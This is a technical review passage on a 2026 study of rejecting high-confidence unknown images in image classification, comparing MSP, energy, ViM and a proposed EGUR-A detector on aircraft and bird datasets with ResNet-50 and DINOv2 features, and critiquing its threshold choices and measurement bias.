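A stronger network separates the known classes more sharply, which is a drawback when an unknown input resembles one of them. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) compares ResNet-50 with DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, using 50 aircraft models as the known classes and 50 others as the unknown ones. It measures how many unknown images the detector accepts among those to which the classifier gives a confidence of at least 90%.

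With MSP as the score, switching to DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%, but it also raised the share of high-confidence unknowns that the system accepted from 48% to 87%. With energy as the score, the share for known aircraft rose from 20% to 67% and the share for unknowns from 93% to 98%. Chen and colleagues conclude that better features can increase the risk, because confidence only indicates which known class fits best.

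The explanation is convincing, but the comparison overstates the effect because each detector used its default threshold. A system that correctly names only 10% of known aircraft is rejecting or misnaming the other 90%. A system that accepts more known images will usually accept more unknown ones too.

The measure is also biased against MSP, because it selects unknown images by their MSP and then tests whether MSP accepts them. Any threshold at or below 90% would accept all of them. The concern is still reasonable in practice, since many users review only the uncertain cases. An ecologist who checks only photographs below 90% by hand would never see a boar that the classifier labels as a badger with higher confidence.

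Chen and colleagues propose EGUR-A, which accepts an image only if it lies within the usual range of the predicted class's training images, is closer to them than to those of other classes, and has neighbours that mostly belong to that class. A second test measures how far the image lies outside the directions in which the known features vary. When they set every detector to reject 70% of known aircraft, EGUR-A accepted 7% of the high-confidence unknowns and MSP accepted 33%. Few users would tolerate rejecting that many known aircraft.

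EGUR-A again accepted fewer high-confidence unknowns than MSP (20% compared with 26%) in a test on 100 known and 100 unknown bird species, with 41% of known images rejected. Across all the unknown birds, MSP did slightly better, accepting 9.7% compared with EGUR-A's 11.6%.

These experiments aren't few-shot, and EGUR-A would be hard to use with five images per class because it has to estimate the range of each class separately. But they do show that large pretrained networks and more labelled images don't make near unknowns easy to detect. With DINOv2 features, MSP's AUROC on the aircraft is 65%, and no other standard score beats it by more than half a point. The smaller networks in the five-shot tests of Kvinge and colleagues also failed on aircraft models.

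The study also compares MSP with ten later scores that work on the same DINOv2 classifier. On the birds, MSP has the highest AUROC, at 85.2%. On the aircraft, its 64.8% is second to the 65.3% of ViM, a 2022 score that adds the distance from the main directions of the known features. On a larger test with 500 ImageNet classes and the SSB-hard unknowns, ViM reaches 91.8% and MSP only 84.6%, and most of the other scores also beat MSP. MSP is less dependable on this larger test than in the small episodes, but no other score beats it on all three datasets. ViM comes closest, but it has to estimate the directions in which known features vary, and 25 photographs are too few for that.
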